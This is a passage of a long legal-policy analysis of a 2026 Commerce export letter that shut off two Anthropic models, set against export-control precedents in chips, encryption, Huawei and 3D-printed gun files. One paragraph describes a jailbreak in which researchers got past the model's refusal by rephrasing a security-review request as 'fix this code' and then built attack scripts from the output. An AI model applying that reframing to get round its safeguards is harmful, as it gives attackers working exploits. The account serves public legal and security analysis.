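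| Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Every destination and every foreign person | Use by foreign military intelligence | 18 days | Lutnick withdrew the requirement after a patch and commitments |

The 2022 letter to Nvidia was also sudden, but it set a technical threshold. It covered the A100, the H100 and any future chip that roughly matched the A100's performance, so Nvidia could tell which new chips would need a license, and it later designed slower ones that did not. Lutnick's letter named two models and set no threshold, so Anthropic had to guess whether the requirement would apply to a slightly different model.

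Nvidia also got relief within about a week, when the government authorized the exports the company needed to finish developing the H100 and, for a limited time, to support its American customers for the A100. Lutnick's June 26 exemption for trusted partners was a similar correction, but by then Anthropic's American customers had been without the models for two weeks. No one lost chips they already had because of the 2022 letters.

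### What happened to software already in use

The 2025 letters are a closer match because they concerned chip-design software that customers were already using. Engineers use this software to lay out and test a chip before a factory makes it. The three suppliers had been able to sell it to most Chinese customers without a license until BIS told them they needed one for any customer in China, civilian or military.

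Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders, according to an internal letter seen by Reuters. Siemens blocked its Chinese customers' access to some of its software and technology, then restored it in July. Both companies acted on their own reading of the letters they had received, which no court reviewed, so their actions are better evidence of how suppliers behave under threat of penalties than of what the law required.

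The requirement applied to exports after the date of the letter, so a Chinese company that had already installed a program did not have to delete it, and the supplier did not have to retrieve it. But sending an update to China is a new export, because the update is new software. Advice from a support engineer can also be an export if it conveys controlled technology. The customer could therefore keep using the old version but might get no updates to it and no help when it failed.

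License keys strengthened the suppliers' control. Companies often rent chip-design software for a fixed term and need a new key to keep using it afterward. BIS had made clear in December 2024 that it controls such a key in the same way as the program it unlocks. If a supplier could not send a new key, the customer's program would eventually stop running. A letter that stayed in force long enough could therefore gradually withdraw installed software from use, although the 2025 restrictions probably ended too soon for many keys to expire.

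This would be counterproductive for a product with a safety defect. If the design software had contained a serious security flaw, the Chinese users would have kept the flawed version while their supplier waited for permission to send the repair. Anthropic did not have this problem with Fable 5, because it could change its classifier on its own servers. An export letter therefore works as a safety measure only when the customer has no copy of the product.

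The 2025 letters give the government a useful precedent for broad restrictions. In them, BIS cut off a whole country of mostly civilian customers because of a military risk, without issuing a public rule. In 2026 Lutnick extended the same reasoning to all countries. But it is much more plausible that a Chinese chip designer might pass software to its own country's military than that every foreign user of Fable 5 posed an unacceptable risk.

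The purposes were different too. BIS lifted the software restrictions during a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its own controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens did not have to change their products. They could have done little to end the restrictions themselves, because the Trump administration wanted something from Beijing, whereas in June 2026 it wanted something from Anthropic. American engineers could also use the companies' chip-design software as usual throughout the 2025 dispute, but American users of Fable 5 lost it within hours.

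## Whether a license requirement can force a patch

Anthropic patched Fable 5 before Lutnick lifted the license requirement, and the two events were clearly connected. But Lutnick never ordered a patch in the published passages of his letters. A license requirement restricts exports, so it makes a company repair its product only if the company would lose more by giving up those exports than by making the repair.

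### No power to order a repair

ECRA does not expressly authorize the Secretary of Commerce to order a repair, so he would have to stretch a broader power. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional authorities*, he can "require measures for compliance with the export controls", which would normally mean measures such as recordkeeping or customer checks. A patch might qualify if the model's dangerous answers were themselves controlled technology, but Lutnick imposed the license requirement on the models. The Secretary can also detain or seize controlled items "in any form", but seizing the weights of Fable 5 would have taken the model from Anthropic without repairing it.

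The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not expressly authorize the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to order a patch or a recall. *Protective administrative measures*, a section of the EAR, gives BIS four ways to prevent harm by stopping exports: it can withdraw license exceptions, suspend or revoke licenses, temporarily deny a company's export privileges, and deny those of people convicted of certain crimes. The closest thing to a recall is in the licensing rules, which allow BIS to stop a shipment and, if the goods are already on their way, to order their return or unloading at any port. That power is for goods in transit, and the rule does not mention products that customers are already using.

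### The indirect route

Officials who want a patch therefore have to get it indirectly. The argument that they can do so has four steps:

1. BIS may require a license before the provider gives foreign persons the model.
2. BIS may refuse the license, attach conditions to it, or drop the requirement.
3. The provider cannot separate its foreign users from its domestic ones.
4. The provider therefore loses all the model's users until it satisfies BIS, so it patches the model to get them back.

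The legal basis for the license requirement is weak when applied to people who only use a chatbot, since they probably receive no export. But even a legally doubtful requirement puts pressure on a company that obeys it. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer advised other businesses to consider doing the same because negotiation may bring a faster and better result. If companies take that advice, officials will seldom have to defend the requirement in court.

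BIS has the most discretion when deciding whether to drop a requirement. License applications have deadlines and a written procedure for refusals, but requests to withdraw an is-informed letter do not. No public account mentions a license application from Anthropic, and Lutnick ended the matter by withdrawing his letter. While the order was in force, Just Security urged Commerce to publish the steps that would remove the threat. Commerce did not, so outsiders could not tell how effective a patch had to be.

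The pressure did work on Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". This suggests officials would have accepted a patch from the start, but the 90-minute deadline Anthropic described left no time to make one.

The last step is the weakest, because a company may be able to satisfy BIS without patching its model. Mythos 5 came back on June 26 for a list of approved organizations, and neither side reported any change to the model. The suppliers of chip-design software got their Chinese customers back in 2025 because of a trade truce. A provider could also patch its model and still be refused a license, for example if officials wanted more time to secure government computers. The license requirement pressures the company to fix the defect only if officials want it fixed.

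The government was also under pressure. Rozenshtein observed that it wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers were already calling Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. A company that expects officials to give in first can hold out for a smaller patch, but Anthropic was in a poor position to wait because both its newest models were offline.

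### A provider that can check nationality

The argument also assumes that the provider cannot tell which of its users are foreign. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that Anthropic had only each user's email address, internet address and answers to a registration form that did not ask about nationality. Users can easily disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. Even perfect location data would not have shown that an engineer in San Francisco was a foreign national. R Street concluded that the letter made compliance "completely impossible" and so forced Anthropic to cut off everyone.

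That was probably true on the evening of June 12, but it would not be true of a company with a few months to prepare. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the possibility that the total shutdown also served a political purpose. Anthropic did have something to gain from an outage that every customer noticed, but nobody has shown that it had a narrower option ready that night.

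Anthropic was already planning some identity checks. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* describes a policy update of June 8, four days before the letter, that let the company collect verification data from consumer account holders. The date makes it unlikely that Anthropic changed its policy to comply with the letter, as HSF Kramer presumed. An Anthropic engineer quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* said the update applied to only "a small subset of users" and had nothing to do with either model.

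Checks of this kind would have to be stricter to satisfy an export order. Most states' driver's licenses do not show citizenship, according to Gizmodo. A passport does, but a permanent resident would also have to show her green card, and a refugee would need other papers. Business users are even harder to check because when a company's software sends prompts to Fable 5, Anthropic knows which company is paying but may not know which employee wrote them. It would have to rely on the company to check its own staff.

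Solving these problems is expensive, but a company can do it. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality. The June 12 letter was so effective because such checks were missing, and it gave every provider a reason to build them.

Suppose a provider has done this and then receives an identical letter. It shuts out foreign persons and everyone abroad, but keeps serving the same model, still vulnerable to the same jailbreak, to verified citizens and permanent residents in the United States. The provider has fully complied with the letter, yet an American criminal can still use the jailbreak to attack an American hospital.

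A provider that can separate foreign users from domestic ones is also under less pressure to patch. If the model brings in $10 million a day and 40% of that comes from abroad, this provider loses $4 million a day, while one that cannot separate its users loses the full $10 million. The provider losing $4 million may still patch, but it can take longer to decide, and if its foreign business is small it may give that business up instead. This is a perverse result for a safety measure, because the provider that knows most about its customers has the least reason to repair its model.

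Commerce might reply that foreign intelligence services could get the model's answers through Americans. R Street similarly notes that nothing in the directive stopped an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers. But if those answers are controlled technology, the American who forwards them is the exporter, and BIS would normally have to pursue her. BIS could also act against the provider if it knew what she was doing, but that would not give BIS the power to withdraw the model from every other American.

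### What a license condition can require

BIS might try to reach the domestic version through a license condition. It could let the provider serve foreign users only if the provider patched the model for everyone.

BIS has considerable freedom in the license conditions it asks for. While reviewing an application, it can ask the applicant to accept "proposed conditions or riders". Once BIS grants the license, which normally lasts four years, the exporter is responsible for most of the conditions and must explain them in writing to any other party they bind. Some exports carry demanding requirements. Before a company can send a satellite abroad for launch, the Defense Department must approve its plan for controlling technology transfer, and the National Security Agency must approve a separate encryption plan. The company must also arrange for the Defense Department to monitor all launch activities.

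By analogy, BIS could license exports of a model on condition that CAISI test its safeguards first and that the provider keep a particular classifier running. A provider that then switched the classifier off would violate the license and would risk the penalties for an illegal export.

One legal limit on these conditions comes from the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, which requires the licensing procedure to carry out the policy that Congress set in ECRA. A classifier that makes a model less useful to Russian military intelligence serves that policy, but one that protects American teenagers from bad medical advice does not, even if it is sensible.

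A condition must also concern the license. Congress allowed the Secretary to impose conditions on Americans "with respect to such licenses", which gives him some room to regulate what a licensee does at home. If one copy of the model serves users everywhere, a condition on its safeguards will affect Americans too. BIS would have more trouble justifying a condition on a separate model for verified Americans, although it could argue that they might pass its answers on to foreigners. A condition cannot force a repair on a company that is willing to stop exporting, because the company can turn the license down, lose its foreign users and keep running the unpatched model at home.

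Congress also barred any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The ban did not stop Nvidia and AMD from agreeing in August 2025 to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Critics objected that this was an unlawful fee, and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Neither company had much reason to complain, because each wanted its licenses. Anthropic's promise of computing power for government testing would have raised a similar question if BIS had made it a condition of a license. But Anthropic made it while negotiating the end of the license requirement, and the ban on fees covers only applications and similar requests.

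In the same section, Congress made a nonbinding request that BIS generally decide on applications within 30 days. If Anthropic had applied for a license and BIS had refused, the company should at least have received the written reasons that it found missing from Lutnick's letter. Those reasons would have helped the engineers who had to design the patch.

Finally, under the EAR, an exporter that has shipped under a license is no longer bound by the license's conditions once it can export the same item without one. If BIS wants a classifier to stay in place under threat of penalties, it therefore has to keep the license requirement, with all its burdens.

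Lutnick ended the requirement and relied on Anthropic's commitments instead. Unlike breaching a license condition, breaking such a commitment is not in itself a violation, and the only sanction he mentioned was a new license requirement. A new letter would be effective until Anthropic could sort its users, and less effective after that.

### Products changed to satisfy export rules

American companies have often changed their products to satisfy export rules. When they could separate their markets, they usually treated foreign customers differently and left the domestic product alone, as the provider with identity checks could do.

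In the early 1990s the United States controlled strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could easily get export approval for some products if the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, was no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, maker of the leading web browser, therefore made an international version with 40-bit keys and an American version with 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the international version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

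Many Americans also used the weaker browser, because anyone could download it, while getting the strong one took extra steps so that Netscape could check who was entitled to it. As with Fable 5, a rule about foreigners affected Americans because the company had no easy way to tell which users were foreign.

Lotus found a different compromise for the international edition of Notes, its email and document program. In 1996 it began using 64-bit keys abroad but encrypted 24 bits of each key so that only the National Security Agency could read them. The agency then had to guess only the other 40 bits, while everyone else had to guess all 64. Foreign customers got better protection against criminals and business rivals, but not against American intelligence.

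The government made a more ambitious bargain at the end of 1996. It moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and on December 30 Commerce published a rule that let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery. Key recovery lets an authorized third party, such as an escrow agent, obtain the key to a message so that police with legal authority can read it. Each company had to submit a plan with milestones, and Commerce renewed the company's permission every six months if it was making progress.

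Many companies filed plans, and Digital Equipment, Cylink and Trusted Information Systems were among the first to get approval, early in 1997. Some firms were interested in the technology because an employer may want to recover the files of an employee who has lost a password. But few customers wanted a product that kept a spare key for the government. A group of prominent cryptographers also warned in 1997 that the systems would be costly and would create new targets for attackers. Foreign competitors were free to sell strong encryption without a spare key.

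Commerce also made exceptions for trusted recipients. In 1997 it allowed Netscape and Microsoft to export browsers that switched to 128-bit encryption when they connected to an approved bank. Lutnick's letter of June 26, 2026 similarly let listed organizations use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed offline.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to break a 56-bit key in less than three days, so the concession companies had earned with their plans was no longer worth much. That September the government announced it would allow 56-bit exports without key recovery, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most foreign markets after a technical review. Most companies had gained two years of exports by promising to develop a feature they never had to sell widely.

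The 1996 terms are the closest precedent for the commitments that ended the June 2026 order, because Commerce traded permission to export for promises about future products. But the 1996 terms were public, were open to every company, and had milestones and an end date. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic's commitments to Lutnick had none of these features.

Nvidia changed its products in response to a license requirement, without making any promises. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses to send China chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It later sold a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Both new chips fell below the data exchange threshold but computed about as fast as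 the originals on most AI work.

BIS closed this gap a year later by dropping the data-speed threshold and setting new performance limits. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored less than 2,400 on BIS's main performance measure, compared with almost 16,000 for the H100. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments. A company can design a product to meet a published threshold, but the government can change the threshold later.

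Netscape's 40-bit browser and Nvidia's chips for China were deliberately worse than the products sold at home. Key recovery was a new feature, though the cryptographers thought it weakened security too. None of the three changes repaired a safety defect. In each case the government wanted either to limit what foreigners could do or to keep its own ability to read what they wrote. Export law is well suited to both aims.

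Like these changes, Fable 5's new classifier makes the product less capable, in this case even for harmless programming. But Anthropic put it on the model it offered to everyone, including Americans. Nothing in the earlier cases suggests that a company able to run two versions would have applied such a change to both.

The weakened encryption also remained a security problem long after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which tricked some browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys. Programmers had left support for those keys in their software for about 15 years after they stopped needing it. The attack worked on Americans as well as foreigners, and one of the vulnerable websites belonged to the National Security Agency.

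### When export controls block a patch

A license requirement can also prevent a repair, because sending a patch abroad is an export. The 2025 letters on chip-design software created a risk that Chinese engineers would not receive patches. A much larger case arose in May 2019, when BIS added the Chinese company Huawei to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a license to receive American items.

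Huawei's phones ran on Google's Android operating system. Huawei could still use the parts of Android that Google had published, because published software is generally outside the EAR. But Google also supplied proprietary apps and technical support, and it began to suspend that business soon after the listing. Owners of existing Huawei phones, many of them in Europe, risked losing security updates because of a dispute between the United States and Huawei.

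Within days, on May 20, BIS issued a temporary general license covering every supplier. It allowed companies to send software updates and patches to Huawei phones that had been on sale by May 16, keep existing networks running, and tell Huawei about security vulnerabilities. Google resumed its updates for the time being.

The first license lasted 90 days. BIS extended it several times, then let it expire in August 2020, keeping only a narrow permission for security research on existing networks and equipment. Ordinary phone updates were no longer covered. BIS had recognized that people with Huawei phones needed patches regardless of what Huawei had done, but it treated those patches as temporary relief while customers moved to other suppliers. If officials required a license for a defective program, they would need to include a similar exemption from the start, because the requirement would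 normally apply to the repaired version too.

Export controls can also block the information that engineers need to write a patch. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools for "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defenses to extract data or take control. Members were worried about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version that would have required a license for every destination except Canada.

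Security researchers objected that the proposal also covered much of their own work. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to show how an attacker could exploit it, and the proposed controls on technology for developing intrusion software could have covered that explanation. The researcher might have needed a license to send the explanation to a software company in Germany, or to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. The commentary *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) says that the vague definitions covered legitimate penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own systems, and that the opposition forced Commerce to withdraw the rule.

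The United States then renegotiated the text with the other Wassenaar countries. Katie Moussouris, who criticized the Fable 5 order in 2026, was one of the technical experts who helped the American delegation. In December 2017 the group agreed to exclude vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents from the controls on technology. BIS adopted both exclusions in its October 2021 rule. Under that rule, disclosing a vulnerability includes reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it and analyzing it with them.

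*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the law cannot separate offensive from defensive uses of these tools because there is no real difference between them. The 2021 rule is a partial answer because it depends on who receives the information and whether they need it for a repair, not on whether the code itself is good or bad. That works when the recipient is a known software company, but it would be much less useful for an anonymous person who asks a chatbot to examine some code.

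The jailbreak shows how hard the distinction can be for a model, because a defender who wants to repair her program might type the same prompt. According to Moussouris in Fortune (2026), the Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. It refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues. When they asked it to "fix this code", it produced patches, and the researchers then manually turned its output into scripts.

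The published passages of the June 12 letter contain no exclusion like those in the 2021 rule. Those exclusions would not have applied automatically either, because they belong to particular entries on the control list, and Lutnick's military-intelligence rule covers items whether or not they are listed. His order therefore also took Mythos 5 away from organizations using it to repair their own software. According to the commentary, Project Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The shutdown delayed some work to find and fix other vulnerabilities, by about two weeks for the approved American organizations and longer for the rest.

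### Foreign staff and the repair of a model

The letter could also have slowed Anthropic's own repair of the two models. Fortune reported that the company's noncitizen employees would no longer be allowed to use or work on them, though the letter did not cover permanent residents. Axios reported that the letter immediately affected Anthropic, where many foreign-born workers need access to the models.

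Any engineer on a work visa needed a license to handle the weights. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading, a company might also need licenses for foreign staff who develop or maintain its AI infrastructure, whether they work in the United States or abroad. A company can reassign the work to American staff, but the people who know the model best may not be among them.

The patch was a new classifier, which is a separate program, and the letter named only the two models. A foreign engineer could therefore probably have written or trained the classifier without a license, as long as she did not need Fable 5 itself. But someone had to test the classifier by running the jailbreak against the combined system, and Anthropic read the letter as barring foreign persons from doing that. Anthropic has not described how it divided the work.

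Lutnick corrected part of this on June 26, when he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Since the two share one underlying model, the exemption presumably let foreign engineers work on the shared weights again. They still had no express permission to use Fable 5 with its safeguards attached, as anyone testing the patch would need to do.

BIS's ordinary licensing rules already contained a better template. When BIS licenses a company to receive technology, the license normally covers the company's permanent and regular foreign employees, unless a license condition excludes them. Lutnick could have written a similar exemption for Anthropic's staff into the first letter and limited it to work on the repair. Anthropic knew who these people were, so it could have applied the exemption that evening.

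Outside researchers need similar treatment. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it launched a program to collect possible cyber jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a website where security researchers report flaws to companies. A researcher in Berlin can report a jailbreak without exporting anything from the United States, but she has to use Fable 5 to find one. Anthropic would have needed a license to give her access if the June 12 letter had still been in force.

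## Orders to take published software down, and open-weight models

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because its users had never had a copy. The closest older precedent for the June 12 letter involved a publisher that had given copies to anyone who wanted one. In May 2013 the State Department told a small Texas organization to remove files with instructions for 3D printing guns from its website because foreigners could download them.

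### The 2013 letter to Defense Distributed

The organization, Defense Distributed, began posting its files in 2012, free to anyone in the world. The best known were for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires a single shot. Much of this account comes from a federal appeals court decision, the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). Judge Edith Jones noted in her dissent that people had downloaded the Liberator files "hundreds of thousands of times".

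The State Department office that licenses arms exports sent the letter on May 8, 2013. Officials wrote that Defense Distributed "may have released" controlled technical data without authorization. They told it to remove the files from public access immediately and to ask the department for a ruling on whether the files were controlled.

The department reasoned that the files were technical data about weapons on the U.S. Munitions List. Under its regulations, disclosing such data to a foreign person was an export, even inside the United States. It concluded that posting a file where foreigners could download it was also an export, so Defense Distributed needed approval first. Jones wrote that in nearly forty years of arms-export controls, the department had never tried to enforce them against an internet posting. A willful violation could mean 20 years in prison, so in her view the group had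 "no practical choice" but to obey.

In the 2013 letter, State Department officials expressly demanded removal, whereas the published passages of Lutnick's June 12 letter mention only licenses. But the State Department claimed to be enforcing a rule that already applied to everyone, and it tied the removal to a specific question that it committed to answering.

Defense Distributed took the files down and asked for the ruling. Under the regulations, an applicant could request faster treatment after 45 days without an answer, but the department took nearly two years and ruled only after the group had sued. Lawfare reports that the department found six of the original files to be controlled. The department let the group repost some of the others. The removal, which was supposed to last only until officials had classified the files, therefore kept uncontrolled material off the group's website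 for nearly two years.

As with Fable 5, Americans lost access to something they were allowed to have. The Fifth Circuit majority wrote that the publication would unquestionably have been legal if the group could have limited it to US citizens, which is not possible on an ordinary public web page.

The letter also failed to get the files off the internet. In 2016 people were still sharing all of them on sites such as The Pirate Bay. The letter had more effect on files that Defense Distributed had not yet posted, because the group held those back while it waited for approval.

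### The Fifth Circuit's decision

Defense Distributed argued that the approval requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts rarely allow such rules. The group asked for an injunction so that it could post files while the case continued. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2015), and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in September 2016 by two votes to one.

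The majority compared the harm each side would suffer if the court's early ruling proved wrong. If Defense Distributed had to wait and later won, it would have lost its constitutional rights for a time. If it posted its files and later lost, foreign websites would keep them available "essentially forever". The majority thought the permanent harm was worse.

The court did not decide whether posting a file is an export or whether the files are speech, and called both questions difficult. Jones would have answered them, and thought the department's use of its export rules against a domestic website appeared to violate both the statute and the First Amendment. The decision gives the 2013 letter only modest support, because the court left the restriction in force without finding it lawful.

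The majority's reasoning strongly supports stopping a developer before it publishes model weights, because nobody could get them back afterward. It is much weaker for a hosted model. If a court had let Anthropic keep Fable 5 online during a lawsuit and the government had then won, Anthropic could have switched the model off the same day. The only things it couldn't have taken back were the answers the model had already given, most of which were harmless.

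### The settlement and the states' lawsuit

In 2015 the government told the Texas court that the files were "the functional equivalent of defense articles", and that terrorists or embargoed countries could use them to make guns that metal detectors would miss. It was still defending the restriction in April 2018, but later that month it agreed to a tentative settlement that gave Defense Distributed most of what it wanted.

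The two sides signed the agreement on June 29, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023). The State Department promised to propose a rule permanently removing the files from the Munitions List. In the meantime, it would remove them temporarily and send Defense Distributed a letter approving their release. It took both interim steps on July 27, 2018.

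Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later, and eleven more states soon joined them. Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle quickly blocked the release, but Defense Distributed later said it had posted the files as soon as it received the letter.

In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), Judge Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington struck down the temporary change and the letter. The department had not given Congress the 30 days' notice required by law before removing an item from the Munitions List. It had also considered only whether small guns gave the United States a military or intelligence advantage, although Congress had told it to consider world peace, national security and foreign policy. And it had never explained why files it had called a threat to national security in April were harmless by July.

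Lasnik added that the administrative record contained no evidence that the files had been widely available before July 27, 2018. This is hard to reconcile with the Fifth Circuit's account of copies on The Pirate Bay. The State Department could have argued that controlling the files was pointless, but it had put nothing about this in the record.

### A special rule for gun files

The government then moved most ordinary firearms, and the files for making them, from the State Department's list to Commerce's. Commerce generally does not control published software, so under its original proposal, anyone could have removed a gun file from EAR control by posting it online.

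Many public comments objected to this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position. Its *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) added an exception for files that are ready to load into a machine to produce a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that American law treats as the gun). Such a file remains under the EAR even after someone posts it online.

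BIS admitted that 3D-printed guns had little military value and relied on other interests, such as fighting arms trafficking and keeping weapons from dangerous groups. It still allowed people in the United States to discuss the files, publish books about gunmaking, and give each other the files by hand or by mail, as long as no foreign person received them.

Another judge on Lasnik's court blocked the transfer of the gun files in March 2020. An appeals court lifted the block the next year because it found that courts had no authority to review the changes, Courthouse News reported. The exception took full effect on May 26, 2021. In the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), BIS reminded publishers that they need a license before posting a covered file. Covered files include design files that software can convert into machine instructions with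 little or no help from a person.

Defense Distributed adapted by excluding people outside the United States from its website, according to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), and it continues to supply most Americans. An AI company with good identity checks could respond to an export order the same way.

New Jersey used state law, not export law, against untraceable guns within its borders. In 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed for negligence and public nuisance. The legislature then made it a crime to give code for printing a gun to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed or registered manufacturer. Defense Distributed now also turns away people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms license.

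### Encryption and the First Amendment

The argument that computer code is speech began with encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Strong encryption was then on the Munitions List, so federal prosecutors investigated whether he had exported a weapon without a license. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on whether he had broken the law or whether PGP was speech.

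Supporters of PGP also exported it openly by printing the source code in books, which the controls did not cover. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a textbook containing encryption source code but would need a license to export a floppy disk with the same code. He sued, and a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., ruled against him in 1996. The judge assumed, without deciding, that source code was speech, and held that the government could restrict the disk because its concern was what the code did, not any idea the code expressed. The appeals court sent the case back after control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, and the case ended without a ruling on appeal. The 1996 decision binds no other judge, but a lawyer could still cite it in the same court, where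 Anthropic's customer sued over the June 12 letter.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, had more success at first. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority found that cryptographers' source code was expression because they used it to explain their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. It also objected that the licensing rules gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked proper safeguards, a complaint many lawyers later made about Lutnick's letter. But the court withdrew the opinion that September to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place because the dispute became moot. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, even in California, where Anthropic is based.

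The third challenger was Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. This ruling still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. The court sent the case back without striking down the export rules, leaving a trial judge to decide whether they were justified under intermediate scrutiny, which allows some limits on speech if they serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas.

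The Second Circuit, which covers New York, used the same test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court treated source code and object code as speech when programmers use them to communicate with each other. But it found that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which was not speech.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit went further in the government's direction, holding that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code and that anyone who wants its protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates something. The court rejected the comparison of code to a musical score because a program, unlike a score, can do something by itself. Judges must now consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it expresses.

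The court never applied this test to the gun files. It upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's case because the company had not explained what each file was or what it communicated, and had turned down a chance to add these details. The decision binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the ruling created a split among the appeals courts, and asks whether code that communicates must show any further sign of expressiveness to be covered. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices had not decided by early December whether to hear the case.

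### Are model weights speech?

An AI company would have trouble using these cases to defend its weights. *Junger* protects source code because people can read it, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights and learn what its developer meant to express. A developer that publishes weights for other researchers to study and modify has the best claim, since it is at least communicating with people who understand the subject. The Third Circuit might still ask what the weights communicate beyond what they make a computer do. Anthropic's claim is weaker because it keeps its weights secret and so communicates nothing through them.

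A hosted model's answers look much more like speech, and users have their own interest in receiving them. It is unsettled whose speech they are. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

If the answers are protected speech, Lutnick's letter would have been hard to defend even under intermediate scrutiny, which does not allow the government to restrict much more speech than it needs to. As Anthropic understood it, the letter barred foreigners from every answer, including help with a school essay, because some answers might help an attacker. An order that covered only working attack code would have a much better chance of surviving, because it would target what the code does, as in *Corley*.

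Commerce took a similar position on gun files in 2020, when it wrote that restricting such "functional technology and software" does not violate the First Amendment. That reasoning is easier to apply to a file used for little except making a gun than to a general-purpose model.

### What counts as published

For AI companies, the EAR's exclusion for published software may be more useful than the First Amendment. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the EAR do not cover unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include public libraries, open conferences, public websites, and subscriptions that anyone can buy. The exclusion also covers work that an author has sent to a journal, intending to make it public if the journal accepts it.

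There are two exceptions, neither of which mentions AI models. The first covers the gun files. The second keeps published encryption software under the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. For unusual kinds of encryption, these include telling BIS and the National Security Agency where the source code is.

Weights that anyone may download from a public website clearly fall within the exclusion. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b this way in August 2025, under a license that lets people copy and share it. An is-informed letter about those weights would have no legal effect, because even the military-intelligence rule applies only to items subject to the EAR. Some developers call a model open but restrict who may have it or pass it on. Commerce could argue that such a model is not published, although restrictions on using a model are different from restrictions on sharing it.

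The law is less clear if a letter arrives before the developer has posted anything. Commerce could argue that the weights are still unpublished, so letting the first foreigner download them is an export. The developer could answer that the exclusion for published software does not depend on permission, and that BIS would not have needed a special rule to control the posting of gun files if it could already forbid it. The developer has the better argument on the text, but no court appears to have decided the point. If that argument is correct, Anthropic could have avoided the June 12 letter's restrictions on Fable 5 by publishing the weights. It had strong commercial and safety reasons not to, but a company that always meant to release its weights would have an incentive to do so sooner.

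BIS could close this gap by adding AI models to the exceptions to its exclusion for published software, as it did for files used to make guns. Its 2025 AI Diffusion Rule instead did not control open-weight models.

### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to a copy on an internet forum, and the weights spread through file sharing. Meta asked some websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

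The exclusion does not specify who must make software available or whether that person needs the owner's consent. On a literal reading, leaked weights could count as published once anyone can download them. Controlling a file that foreign intelligence services already have would also do little good.

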